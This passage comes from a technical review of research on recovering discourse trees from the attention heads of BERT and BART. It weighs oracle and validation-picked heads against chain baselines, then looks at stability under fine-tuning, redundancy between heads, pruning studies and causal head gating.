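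Random numbers contain no such knowledge, but they also beat the heads once the algorithm receives sentence boundaries. On GUM, the random matrices of Xiao and colleagues score the equivalent of 43% on the original measure when given these boundaries, while BERT's oracle head scores 33.0 on a later version of the treebank. On RST-DT, adding the boundaries raises the score by 31 points, about three times the gain from training BERT. A head that had only learned to treat some full stops as boundaries could therefore account for the whole gain from training. Huber and Carenini do not report a test in which the heads also receive sentence boundaries.

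A Span score also doesn't show how much of the large-scale structure a head captures, because most human spans are small. Of the 2,308 spans in the RST-DT test articles, 780 cover two EDUs and another 657 cover three or four. Only 454 cover nine or more EDUs without covering the whole article. Trees that matched only the two-EDU spans and the 38 whole-article spans, which match automatically, would score 35.4, almost the same as the 35.7 of BERT's oracle head. BERT's correct spans are unlikely to be exactly these, but a head could score 35.7 even if its trees got almost nothing right about how paragraphs fit together. Huber and Carenini do not break their scores down by span size.

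### Dependency trees

For dependency trees, the untrained network is the weaker baseline. Its best BERT head has a UAS of 13.3% on RST-DT, and training adds 32 points, but the plain chain scores 40.4%. The table compares the oracle heads with those that would have been selected using the validation documents. The scores for the selected heads are calculated here by subtracting the drops in Huber and Carenini's appendix from their main results.

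| Model | RST-DT, oracle head | RST-DT, picked head | GUM, oracle head | GUM, picked head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.3 | 40.4 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| BERT, IMDB | 42.8 | 40.4 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| BERT, Yelp | 42.3 | 40.4 | 43.7 | 43.7 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 42.9 | 40.4 | 43.5 | 42.6 |
| BERT, MNLI | 41.8 | 40.4 | 43.3 | 42.8 |
| BART | 41.7 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 41.8 |
| BART, CNN and Daily Mail | 44.3 | 40.3 | 42.8 | 42.1 |
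| BART, XSUM | 41.9 | 38.5 | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| BART, SQuAD | 43.2 | 38.6 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Chain baseline | 40.4 | 40.4 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

With oracle heads, 16 of the 18 results beat the chain, which supports Huber and Carenini's statement that the vast majority do. With picked heads, only seven do, all on GUM. Huber and Carenini report that the realistic choice of head lowers scores by an average of 1.55 points for BERT and 1.33 for BART across both treebanks and both kinds of tree. The average drop is larger for dependency trees on RST-DT, at 2.6 points for BERT and 3.7 for BART, which is enough to remove every lead over the chain.

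All five BERT models score exactly 40.4, the same as the chain. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, since their oracle heads' scores range from 41.8 to 45.3. Most likely, the heads selected on the validation documents produce trees that are identical to the chain or very close to it. BERT does have a few previous-token heads, which the Eisner algorithm would turn into chains. Huber and Carenini do not say that this happened, and confirming it would require examining the trees.

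If this inference is correct, no BERT head clearly beat the chain on the validation articles, not even the one that leads it by 4.9 points on the test articles. That lead is about 113 attachments, or three per article, and it apparently disappeared on a different set of *Wall Street Journal* articles. This is a good reason not to rely on oracle scores from a test set of this size, particularly when the oracle can choose among 144 or 192 heads.

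BERT does better on GUM. The pretrained model's picked head scores as well as its oracle head and beats the chain by 3.5 points, while the four fine-tuned models beat it by 0.9 to 2.0. BART's results are close to the chain or below it. With so few test documents, the smaller leads could easily be noise. The 3.5-point lead is the best evidence that any of these heads captures more about dependencies than which EDU came just before. It isn't clear why this lead appears on GUM but not on news, since the chain is no weaker on GUM.

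Part of the lead might again come from sentence boundaries. The chain attaches the first EDU of a sentence to the last EDU of the previous sentence, which often holds a minor detail. A slightly better rule would attach each sentence's first EDU to the first EDU of the previous sentence and use the chain only within sentences, which requires only the text's full stops. In the museum text, this rule attaches the refunds to the closure instead of the broken heating, so it gets all three attachments right, while the chain gets two. Huber and Carenini did not include a sentence-aware rule among their baselines, so it is unknown whether BERT's head would beat one.

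### Does fine-tuning improve the trees?

Fine-tuning slightly harms BERT's trees and mostly improves BART's, judging by the oracle heads. Huber and Carenini suggest that this is partly because BERT has a stricter limit on input length, which may prevent it from learning long-distance links during fine-tuning. They also argue that sentiment analysis suits discourse better than natural language inference does, because reviews can have a complex structure while inference involves only pairs of sentences.

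The picked heads' scores give little support to this second argument. For dependency trees on RST-DT, the sentiment and inference models all score 40.4. For constituency trees on GUM, the inference model scores 32.1, which is above the sentiment models trained on Yelp (29.0) and IMDB (29.2) but just below the one trained on SST-2 (32.3).

The advantage of the summarizers holds up better for constituency trees. The head chosen on validation documents from the CNN and Daily Mail model scores 40.9 on RST-DT, compared with 38.7 for pretrained BART. Both the training texts and RST-DT are news, which may explain the improvement. But the model trained to answer questions also beats pretrained BART on RST-DT, with 40.1, while scoring lower on GUM, with 29.2 compared with 31.5. So fine-tuning can improve a model's trees for one kind of text and make them worse for another.

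The dependency trees from the CNN and Daily Mail model also resemble the chain most closely. Huber and Carenini did not find this surprising, because the articles in that dataset tend to put their most important content first. A summarizer trained on them can do well by relying on the order of the text.

### Overlap with supervised parsers

Huber and Carenini also compared the heads' trees with the supervised parser's on the GUM documents. The heads' constituency trees overlap most with the parser's and very little with left- or right-branching trees, so the heads are not simply producing one of those two shapes. This doesn't show that the heads work like a parser, because the comparison again leaves out the rules that keep sentences intact, and a parser trained on human trees will usually keep them intact too.

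Huber and Carenini then looked only at the parts of the trees that the models got right. The supervised parsers had missed more than 20% of the correct spans and more than 16% of the correct attachments. They conclude that the models capture information that complements the parsers, and propose combining the two.

These extra finds are a modest share of the human trees. BERT gets 33.0% of GUM's spans right, and a fifth of those, or 6.6% of all spans, are extra finds. For attachments, the share is 16% of 45.2%, or about 7%. A combined system could gain about seven points, but only if it always chose correctly between the parser and the head.

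The figures don't show that the correct spans and attachments BERT finds and the parser misses reflect discourse knowledge, either. The parser trained on GUM misses about 41% of all human spans. If BERT's correct spans were unrelated to the parser's, the parser would miss about 41% of those too. It misses closer to half that, so BERT mostly finds spans that the parser also finds, presumably the easier ones. For attachments, the obvious control is the chain, which must also get some right that the parser misses, but Huber and Carenini don't report how many.

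### Parsers that learn from other labels

Huber and Carenini write that the heads outperform "distantly supervised models", which learn discourse structure from labels meant for another task. The only such models in their results are the two summarizers. A system from their 2020 paper does considerably better than any head. They created its training data from Yelp reviews, which had ratings but no discourse trees. A neural network estimated the sentiment and importance of each EDU, and a search algorithm looked for a tree in which these estimates combined to match the review's rating.

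This produced trees for 250,000 reviews. The 2017 parser, trained on these trees instead of human ones, scored 55.8 on RST-DT, 15 points above the best BART head. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the search algorithm had to complete each sentence before linking it to another, and a parser trained on its trees can learn to do the same. Even so, the parser beat the sentence-aware right-branching rule by seven points, which no BERT or BART head comes close to doing.

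### The best supervised parsers

Parsers trained on human trees have improved a good deal since 2017. *Worth Their Weights?* compares several under uniform conditions on the same 38 RST-DT articles. The table shows some of its results, along with the agreement between human annotators on a different set of RST-DT articles. A span counts towards the Full score only if its nuclearity and relation are also correct.

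| System | Source of the EDUs | Span | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with 1 billion parameters | Annotators | 79.5 | 56.5 |
| Encoder with 150 million parameters | Annotators | 76.3 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | Annotators | 77.8 | 57.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, fine-tuned | The parser itself | 76.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B, given five examples | Annotators | 60.9 | 28.1 |
| Agreement between two annotators | – | 78.7 | 55.0 |

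When annotators supply the EDUs, the best parser now matches the human trees about as well as two annotators match each other. Gessler and Zeldes credit the highest Full score, 58.1, to a 2024 parser by Maekawa and colleagues that uses a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

Parsers that have to find the EDUs themselves have improved just as clearly. *Bridging Discourse Treebanks with a Unified Rhetorical Structure Parser* (Chistova, 2025) lists Span scores of 62.3 for a system from 2020, 68.4 for two from 2021 and 74.8 for one from 2024, though their set-ups differ. The best score in 2026 is 76.7. These parsers start with less information than the BERT and BART heads, which are always given EDUs marked by humans.

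Sediqin and Argamon report a much higher Span score of 89.2 for a parser that looks up similar annotated examples as it builds the tree. They call their measure the "original RST-Parseval variant", which could mean either of the two measures. If it is RST Parseval, the score is equivalent to about 78 on the original measure, in line with the other parsers. If it is the original measure, the parser's agreement with the human trees is ten points higher than the agreement between two annotators.

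Large spans are difficult even for the best parsers, as they are for annotators. The parser with a Span score of 79.5 finds 94% of two-EDU spans, but only 59% of those with 9 to 16 EDUs and 33% of those with 33 or more, excluding whole articles. Reporting extraction scores by span size would show whether any head finds more of these large spans than an untrained network does.

Model size doesn't explain the gap between the heads and the supervised parsers. The parser built on the 150-million-parameter encoder, which is only slightly larger than BERT-base, scores 40 points higher than BERT's oracle head after training on 309 annotated articles. Some of that gap must come from learning the annotators' conventions. The parser can also use the encoder's hidden states instead of a single attention matrix, so it may be using discourse information that doesn't show up in any single head. The scores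 don't show how much each advantage contributes.

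## Do the same heads carry the structure after fine-tuning?

The scores for BERT, BART and their fine-tuned versions come from the best head in each model, which could differ between models. Huber and Carenini therefore asked whether discourse structure stays in the same heads after fine-tuning or whether the model relearns it.

### Maps of every head

Huber and Carenini scored the trees from each head separately and drew the results as heatmaps by layer and head. Good constituency heads are mostly in the higher layers, while good dependency heads are found throughout. This pattern looks much the same before and after fine-tuning for sentiment analysis, inference, summarization or question answering, and on both RST-DT and GUM. The group of high-scoring heads stays mostly the same across versions of the model, although the top-scoring head changes. Huber and Carenini conclude that the discourse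 information is "robust and general" and needs only minor adjustment for each task.

The change of top head is a minor objection, since a small difference in scores on 20 documents can put another high-scoring head first. A bigger weakness is that Huber and Carenini judged the similarity of the heatmaps by eye. A rank correlation between the scores of all 144 BERT heads before and after fine-tuning would measure that similarity.

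### Comparing the trees themselves

A head could keep the same score after fine-tuning and still produce different trees. In a document with 50 EDUs, for example, it might get 20 attachments right before and 20 different ones right afterwards. Huber and Carenini compared the trees directly on GUM. They took the ten best heads of each model and kept those that made the top ten in at least two models. They then measured the overlap between every pair of trees and used a t-test to compare pairs from the same head in different models with pairs from different heads.

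In both BERT and BART, trees from the same head were significantly more alike than trees from different heads, for both constituency and dependency trees. In BERT, the effect was stronger for constituency trees. The scale of the dependency plots runs only from about 0.7 to 1, so even different heads seem to agree on most attachments. That leaves less room for trees from the same head to be more alike, and it fits the earlier finding that the dependency trees resemble the chain.

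One BERT head was an exception, with dependency trees that generally differed from those of other heads and from its own in other versions of the model. Huber and Carenini suggest that it holds discourse information specific to each fine-tuning task and recommend studying it further. If they are right, its trees should be more alike across the three sentiment models than between any of those and the inference model. A simpler possibility is that its attention between EDUs is weak, so small changes in the weights produce a different tree.

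The test favours agreement because it excludes any head that fine-tuning changes so much that it makes the top ten in only one model. Such a head would count against the claim. It would help to know how many heads the top tens share. Two sets of ten drawn at random from BERT's 144 heads would share 0.7 on average, so an overlap of four or five would already show that the ranking largely persists.

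The t-test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but they aren't. If the same ten heads led all five BERT models, there would be 50 sets of trees and 1,225 pairs, and each set would appear in 49 of them. All the trees also describe the same 20 documents. Huber and Carenini checked that the similarities were normally distributed with similar variances, but this doesn't address the dependence, which can make a p-value far too small. A permutation test would be safer. It would shuffle the head numbers within each model many times and check how often this gave a gap at least as large as the real one.

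The gap would probably remain under that test, because all the BERT versions started from the same pretrained weights. The fourth head of layer nine, for example, was identical in all of them before fine-tuning. We would expect the versions to agree if fine-tuning left most heads roughly unchanged. Their agreement is enough to reject the idea that each model learned its discourse structure from scratch, but it doesn't show that the new tasks need that structure, because fine-tuning tends to change a head little if the task doesn't use it. The same caution applies to BART in dialogue, where the best head also appears to be stable.

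### How far fine-tuning changes attention

In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) directly measured how much fine-tuning changes each head's attention. They fine-tuned BERT-base on seven tasks, including SST-2 and MNLI, the datasets used for two of Huber and Carenini's models. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its attention matrices before and after fine-tuning, which is 1 if the weights keep the same proportions. The last two layers changed most on every task except the one that uses pairs of Quora questions.

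Good dependency heads are spread across the layers, so many of them are in layers that fine-tuning changes relatively little. Good constituency heads are mostly in the higher layers. If some of them are in layers 11 and 12, where attention changes most, their persistence after fine-tuning is more informative than that of a head in layer three.

Cosine similarity can miss changes that matter for a discourse tree. Many BERT heads put much of their attention on the markers that BERT adds at the start and end of its input, which belong to no EDU. Suppose a token gives 0.9 of its attention to such a marker and 0.1 to one word. If fine-tuning moved the 0.1 to a word in a different EDU, the cosine similarity for that token would still be 0.99. Comparing the EDU scores before and after fine-tuning would avoid this problem.

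The heads may also look more stable if the test documents differ from the fine-tuning data. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, compared hidden states instead of attention. In a sample of 5,000 tokens, they checked whether tokens with similar vectors before fine-tuning still had them afterwards. After training on MNLI, the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the pretrained model. After training on SQuAD, the model stayed close to the original up to layer seven and then diverged sharply. Both models changed considerably more on text from their own task than on Wikipedia sentences.

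A model fine-tuned on IMDB may process GUM's interviews and travel guides much as pretrained BERT does, because they are not film reviews. Its heads might look less stable on film reviews. Researchers could check this without annotated trees, because comparing a head's trees before and after fine-tuning requires only that the text be divided into EDUs. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, also found that fine-tuning largely preserves how the vectors are arranged relative to one another, so stability is the normal outcome and is not specific to discourse.

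The best evidence that a head can persist without being useful comes from research on negation. Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, looked for heads in which the words that a "not" or "no" applies to attend most to that negation word. The best of BERT-base's 144 heads, the fourth in layer eight, had an F1 score of 53.8, compared with 9.0 for the average head. They then fine-tuned BERT ten times to mark the words that the negation applies to, and ten times on a control task that gave each word an arbitrary label, like the one Hewitt and Liang designed for probes.

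| Training | F1 of the best negation head |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 53.8 |
| Pretraining, then arbitrary labels | 53.1 |
| Pretraining, then negation | 67.7 |

The head kept almost all of its sensitivity to negation after training on a task for which negation was irrelevant, so a sensitivity that survives fine-tuning is little evidence that the task uses the head. Zhao and Bethard treat improvement as better evidence, because if a model relies on a pattern of attention, training on a task that needs the pattern should strengthen it more than training on the control task does. By that standard, the evidence was good for the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa but weak for the large ones.

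The same design would work for discourse. Researchers could fine-tune BERT to predict the relation between two spans, fine-tune another copy on arbitrary labels for the same spans, and compare the trees from each head. The existing models lack this control. Huber and Carenini also used only one published model for each dataset, so an apparent difference between tasks could come from variation between training runs.

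A head's attention can also stay the same while its importance to the task changes. The Gradient's *When BERT Plays The Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* describes a project that removed the heads and other components with the lowest importance scores from fine-tuned BERT models. The remaining components differed between training runs on the same task, and even between similar tasks. Heads with potentially interpretable attention patterns were not especially likely to remain.

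### What happens to the quality of the trees

As the oracle scores showed, fine-tuning made BERT's best trees slightly worse and BART's mostly better. Huber and Carenini's appendix also gives the average score of all the heads in each model, which hardly moved. These are the changes from the pretrained model on RST-DT, in percentage points:

| Model | Constituency, average head | Constituency, best head | Dependency, average head | Dependency, best head |
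|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −2.5 |
| BERT, Yelp | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| BERT, SST-2 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −2.4 |
| BERT, MNLI | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| BART, CNN and Daily Mail | +0.2 | +1.8 | 0.0 | +2.6 |
| BART, XSUM | −0.2 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| BART, SQuAD | −0.3 | +1.0 | −0.4 | +1.5 |

Fine-tuning BART for summarization or question answering did not make its heads better at discourse in general. No average across heads changed by more than 0.6 points, although gains in some heads could have cancelled out losses in others. Fine-tuning did raise the score of the best of the 192 heads, but for dependency trees most of that gain disappears when the head is chosen using the validation documents.

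Huber and Carenini's explanations are tentative, and some fit their results poorly. For instance, BERT's input limit cannot explain the losses of the SST-2 and MNLI models. SST-2 consists of single sentences and MNLI of short pairs of texts, which fit easily within the limit, yet these models lost about as much as those trained on longer reviews. A lack of long texts in training could explain their losses instead.

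For question answering, they argue that a model trained to find facts about important entities should develop better dependency trees than constituency trees. On RST-DT, the SQuAD model's best head gained slightly more on dependency trees than on constituency trees, but on GUM it lost 1.1 points on dependency trees and 0.5 on constituency trees.

In XSUM, each article is summarized in one sentence, and Huber and Carenini suspect that dependency structure matters less for summaries this short. The XSUM model's dependency trees got 1.9 points worse on GUM but no worse on RST-DT. With so few test documents and one model per dataset, these differences are too small to support a separate explanation for each task.

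### Separately pretrained copies

Testing whether pretraining reliably produces discourse heads requires models pretrained from different random weights, not just fine-tuned versions of one model. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, released 25 BERT-base models for this kind of question, varying only the starting weights and the order of the training data. They distinguish findings about one set of trained weights from findings about the training procedure. Everything known about discourse trees in BERT's heads is of the first kind, and there appears to be no published test of these trees across the MultiBERTs.

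Such a test could not match heads by number across copies, because the position of the best head can depend on the random initialization, as it did in the small summarizers. *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations* (2024) compared two of the MultiBERTs and found that closely matching attention features were often in heads with different numbers. Merging the two models worked best when heads with different numbers could be paired.

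Studies of decoders suggest which properties might recur. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) followed heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, with nine random starts for each size. These heads consistently appeared after roughly two billion tokens of training, but their layer varied. In the smallest model, for example, they were in either the third or the fourth layer.

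In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of each of 26 small decoders and paired every head with its most similar counterpart in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of these pairs was close to 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. It also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, so it may be even lower for documents with hundreds of words. The hidden states were more alike across copies than the attention was, as one might expect if information is spread through them, but the study used a different similarity measure for each.

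Researchers could extract trees from all 3,600 heads in the MultiBERTs and compare the best trees from each copy. If pretraining reliably concentrates discourse in a few heads, every copy should have a small group of heads, probably in similar layers, whose trees are clearly better than those from a control based only on distance. If the sceptics are right, the heads that recur across copies should be positional, and their trees should be no better than the control's. If discourse is spread through the hidden states, probes should do about equally well in every copy while the quality of the best trees varies. If only some copies have a good discourse head, the published results may be due to chance in one training run.

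The copies would also allow a sounder significance test, Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap. It repeatedly resamples both the copies and the test examples, so the estimated uncertainty includes variation between pretraining runs as well as the choice of documents. Fine-tuning every copy on the same task would show whether the small losses in BERT's trees are typical. For five of the copies, Sellam and colleagues also released 28 snapshots taken during pretraining, which could show when good discourse heads first appear.

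Repeating the analysis on a newer encoder would show whether the result extends beyond BERT's design. ModernBERT, released in 2024, accepts 8,192 tokens, so most annotated documents would fit into a single pass without sliding windows. However, in about two-thirds of its layers, each token can attend only to a narrow stretch of text around it. Heads in those layers cannot link distant paragraphs directly, so any head that captures the structure of a long document should be in the remaining layers.

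## Do the best heads duplicate one another, and what does that say about location?

Even if the same ten heads perform best in every version of a model, they could be near-copies of one another or each capture something different. They could also be only slightly better than the rest. Saying that discourse structure is "in" these heads means something different in each case.

### How far the best heads stand out

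An appendix by Huber and Carenini gives the lowest, median, mean and highest score among the heads of each model. These are the percentages on RST-DT:

| Model | Score | Lowest | Median | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Span | 19.3 | 27.0 | 27.4 | 35.7 |
| Untrained BERT | Span | 21.7 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 25.5 |
| BART | Span | 20.3 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 39.1 |
| Untrained BART | Span | 20.3 | 23.3 | 23.3 | 25.3 |
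| BERT | UAS | 6.6 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 45.3 |
| Untrained BERT | UAS | 7.5 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| BART | UAS | 4.1 | 15.8 | 19.2 | 41.7 |
| Untrained BART | UAS | 8.5 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 12.5 |

Dependency scores are far more skewed than constituency scores. BERT's best dependency head is 28 points above the median, while the worst is only 11 points below it. For constituency trees, the best head is 9 points above the median and the worst is 8 points below it. The constituency scores look more like an ordinary spread than a sign of a few specialized heads, although these summary figures can't rule out that a few heads score well above the rest.

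Training also improves the trees from most heads. In both models, the median trained head beats the best untrained head on both measures. The average BERT head gains 4 Span points from training, compared with 10 for the best head. But BERT's worst heads score lower than any untrained head, perhaps because they have specialised in something unrelated to discourse.

Even by dependency score, BERT does not have one outstanding head and 143 poor ones, and if there is a "subset" of discourse heads, it has no obvious boundary. The median score is 17.4, so the lower half of the heads can average at most that. Since the overall mean is 21.6, the upper half must average at least 25.8, nearly twice the score of the best untrained head.

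The skew may have a simple cause. If one head made every clause attend to the previous clause and another made every clause attend to the next, the Eisner algorithm would turn them into the chain and the inverse chain, which score 40.4% and 12.7%. CKY sums attention in both directions, so the same two heads could yield equally good constituency trees. BERT has heads of both types. This explanation works only if the two directions stay separate when token weights are converted to EDU scores, and Huber and Carenini's description leaves unclear whether they do.

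### Overlap between the leading heads

Huber and Carenini checked whether the leading heads duplicate one another, using the trees from their test of whether heads persist through fine-tuning. They reasoned that if the heads of one model captured the same structure, trees from the same model should be more alike than trees from different models. In BERT, they found no significant difference for either constituency or dependency trees, and concluded that different heads capture different discourse information. In BART, trees of both kinds were significantly more alike when they came from the same model.

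The conclusion about BERT doesn't follow from this test. Some of the pairs from different models compare a head with the same head in another model, and those trees are especially similar. If the same ten heads were the best in all five versions of BERT, there would be 225 pairs within models and 1,000 between models, and 100 of the pairs between models would compare a head with itself. Suppose the trees from any two different heads shared 90% of their spans, and each head produced identical trees in every model. The average overlap would then be 90% within models and 91% between them, so the test would show no extra similarity within models even though the heads were near-duplicates.

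BART's result doesn't establish duplication either. The scale for its constituency overlaps runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, against 0.4 to 0.8 for BERT, so its leading heads may well have less in common. More likely, fine-tuning shifts several of a model's heads in the same direction. For example, the summarizer trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles produces trees that are particularly close to the chain.

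The amount of overlap is more informative than the significance test, especially for dependency trees, where it ranges from about 0.7 to 1 in both models. BERT's best head gets 45.2% of attachments right on GUM. If two heads agree on 70% of attachments, they can both be right on at most about 45%, so they must make the same mistakes on at least about 25%. Heads would share mistakes in this way if their trees were near-chains.

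Two heads might agree on correct attachments because both reflect the discourse, but identical mistakes on this scale point to a common bias in the heads or the algorithm. Comparing trees from pairs of untrained heads would show how much agreement the algorithm alone creates, but Huber and Carenini did not include untrained networks in their comparison.

### Three kinds of redundancy

Heads can be redundant in several ways, none of which implies the others. Two heads may yield the same tree, the model may perform just as well without a particular head, or another head may perform its function once it is removed.

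Two heads with identical attention matrices yield the same tree, but they may copy different information from the words they attend to. A model that needs both kinds of information will do worse if either head is removed.

Conversely, a head may be the only one that links the refunds to the closing, which makes its tree unique. If the task is to decide whether the text is about a museum or a restaurant, removing the head doesn't hurt the model's performance, because the task doesn't require the link.

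Takeover differs from both because another head changes what it does. If two heads already supply the same information, the model can lose one while the other works as before. In a takeover, the replacement may have attended to something different before the removal. Heads in the same layer can't respond immediately, because their input doesn't depend on the removed head. Heads in later layers can, and further training can change any of them. A takeover can also be partial, so that the model still loses some accuracy.

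These differences affect what it means to locate knowledge in a head. When several heads yield the same tree, choosing one as the tree's location is arbitrary, although the group may still be a meaningful location. When a model can perform a task without a head, the task doesn't depend on that head alone, but a researcher may still be able to recover discourse structure from it. If other heads can take over when one is removed, that head may normally be important to the task even though removing it has no visible effect.

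### What happens when researchers remove heads

Pruning studies remove heads by multiplying the output of each one by a gate *g*<sub>h</sub>:

$$\text{layer output} = \sum_{h} g_h \, \text{head}_h(x)$$

Setting a head's gate to 0 instead of 1 removes the head. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed one head at a time from a model that translates English into French. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads significantly changed translation quality when removed, and in half of those cases quality improved. In a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, they could reduce any one layer to a single head without a significant loss of accuracy.

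That does not mean a model can lose all of these heads together. To decide which heads to remove first, Michel and colleagues estimated the importance of each one as

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial g_h} \right|$$

where *L* is the model's loss, a measure of its error, on example *x*. The score measures how sharply the error responds to a slight change in the gate, averaged over many examples. The absolute value stops examples on which the head helps from cancelling out those on which it does harm. Starting with the lowest scores, they could remove about 20% of the heads in the translation model and 40% of those in BERT before performance dropped sharply. If two heads both link a cause to its effect, a model may manage without either one but not without both.

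Other researchers removed far more heads, but they also let the model adapt. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained the gates together with the encoder's other weights and added a penalty for open gates. In *On Attention Redundancy*, Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021) sorted BERT's heads into groups with similar attention, kept one from each group, and then fine-tuned what was left.

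| Study | Model | Heads removed | Further training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and colleagues | English–French translation | 20% | None | Not noticeable |
| Michel and colleagues | BERT | 40% | None | Not noticeable |
| Voita and colleagues | English–Russian translation | 38 of 48 encoder heads | During removal | 0.15 BLEU |
| Voita and colleagues | English–Russian subtitles | 44 of 48 encoder heads | During removal | 0.25 BLEU |
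| Bian and colleagues | BERT | 85% | After removal | Under 5% on four of eight tasks |

BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The full English–Russian models scored roughly 30, so these losses are tiny. However, the last two methods allow the remaining heads to learn to do what the removed heads did. Voita and colleagues found that as the number of heads fell, some that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations. A model that still works after such training may therefore have relied on the removed heads beforehand.

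The spare heads may also have been useful during training. Voita and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as their pruned models, and the small models translated worse than the pruned ones. With five encoder heads, for example, the pruned model scored 28.90 BLEU and the one trained from scratch scored 28.41.

Heads become more uneven in importance as a model learns. Michel and colleagues repeated their head-removal tests throughout the training of a smaller German–English model. In the first two epochs, or passes through the training data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch onwards, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep at least 85% of its score. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues found that the gap between the leading head and the rest widened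 with training when they measured discourse trees. Neither study checked whether the important heads also produced good trees.

Even if they were, discourse might not be the reason. The heads that survived pruning longest in Voita and colleagues' models had identifiable roles, and many attended to the previous or next word. Such a head can be essential to a translation model and also yield a passable discourse tree.

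Bian and colleagues measured the distance between the attention weights of every pair of BERT heads and found that heads in the same or nearby layers were the most alike. The same pattern appeared when they fed BERT random sequences of tokens, which have no discourse structure. They suspect that the markers at the start and end of the input are partly responsible. Heavy attention to these markers could make two heads look almost identical even if they yield different trees.

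The tasks in all three studies also require little use of discourse structure. The translation models worked on sentences, and BERT's tasks involved single sentences or short pairs of texts. A head that linked distant paragraphs would look dispensable in all of them. Removing heads from a summarizer that reads whole articles would be a better test.

Two theoretical papers suggest why a layer can have a few specialised heads and many that can be removed. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a layer needs about one head for each hidden feature of the data, so a layer with *H* heads and *F* features can lose roughly *H* − *F* heads. This result mainly concerns modified forms of the softmax that let irrelevant heads reduce their attention, whereas BERT uses the ordinary softmax. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that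 the number of relations a layer can handle depends mostly on the combined length of its heads' key vectors. Dividing that length among several heads reduces interference between relations, but making each head too small limits what it can represent.

### Heads whose role depends on other heads

Removing one head at a time can miss a head that matters only when certain others are absent. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) instead fitted gates between 0 and 1 for all of a model's heads together. They left the model's weights unchanged and chose gates that helped it predict the correct answer.

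They fitted the gates twice from the same starting point, once with slight pressure to open them and once with slight pressure to close them. Call the resulting gates *G*<sup>+</sup> and *G*<sup>−</sup>. A head that stays open despite the pressure to close is "facilitating", and one that stays closed despite the pressure to open is "interfering". A head that goes whichever way the pressure pushes it is "irrelevant". The scores are

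$$\text{facilitation} = G^-, \qquad \text{interference} = 1 - G^+, \qquad \text{irrelevance} = G^+(1 - G^-)$$

A head with gates of 0.95 and 0.10, for instance, has an irrelevance score of 0.86.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3 decoders with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and repeated every fit with ten random seeds. The table gives the share of heads in the largest model with a facilitation score of at least 0.5:

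| Task | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

On the grammar task, each run identified a fairly small set of facilitating heads, but the set differed from run to run. Nam and colleagues conclude that the model contains several sets of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for the task. Some of the variation may come from the fitting procedure, but treating the heads from one run as the only place where the model handles grammar would be risky. If BERT handled discourse structure in the same way, it could do so in several alternative locations, and removing any one of them might do little harm.

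Redundancy of this kind doesn't rule out specialised sets of heads. In another experiment, Nam and colleagues fitted gates that made a 3-billion-parameter model unable to follow written instructions but still able to work out a task from examples. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth, forming plurals. Accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with instructions, but only from 98% to 92% with examples. Gates meant to do the reverse separated the two abilities less cleanly, reducing accuracy to 0% with examples but also to 21% with instructions.

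The same design could show whether a model handles long discourse links separately from short ones. Researchers would look for gates that preserve the model's accuracy on relations between neighbouring clauses but destroy it on relations between distant ones. Finding gates that also did this on new documents would be much better evidence for a location than a high UAS.

### Does combining heads give better trees?

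If the leading heads capture different parts of the discourse, a tree built from several of them should be better than a tree built from one. Huber and Carenini see combining heads as an opportunity but leave it for future work. So far, the evidence comes mostly from averaging all the heads in a layer. In Xiao and colleagues' summarizer, this gave much worse trees than the best single head did.

Li and colleagues made a similar comparison on STAC, a corpus of chats between players of an online game. They used 50 annotated dialogues to choose either the best of BART's 12 layers, averaging its 16 heads, or the best of its 192 individual heads. They also fine-tuned BART to put shuffled dialogues back in order. These are the F1 scores for attachments on the test dialogues:

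| Model | Best layer, averaged | Best single head |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| BART, reordering everyday dialogues | 56.4 | 57.7 |
| BART, reordering STAC dialogues | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| Chain baseline | 56.8 | 56.8 |

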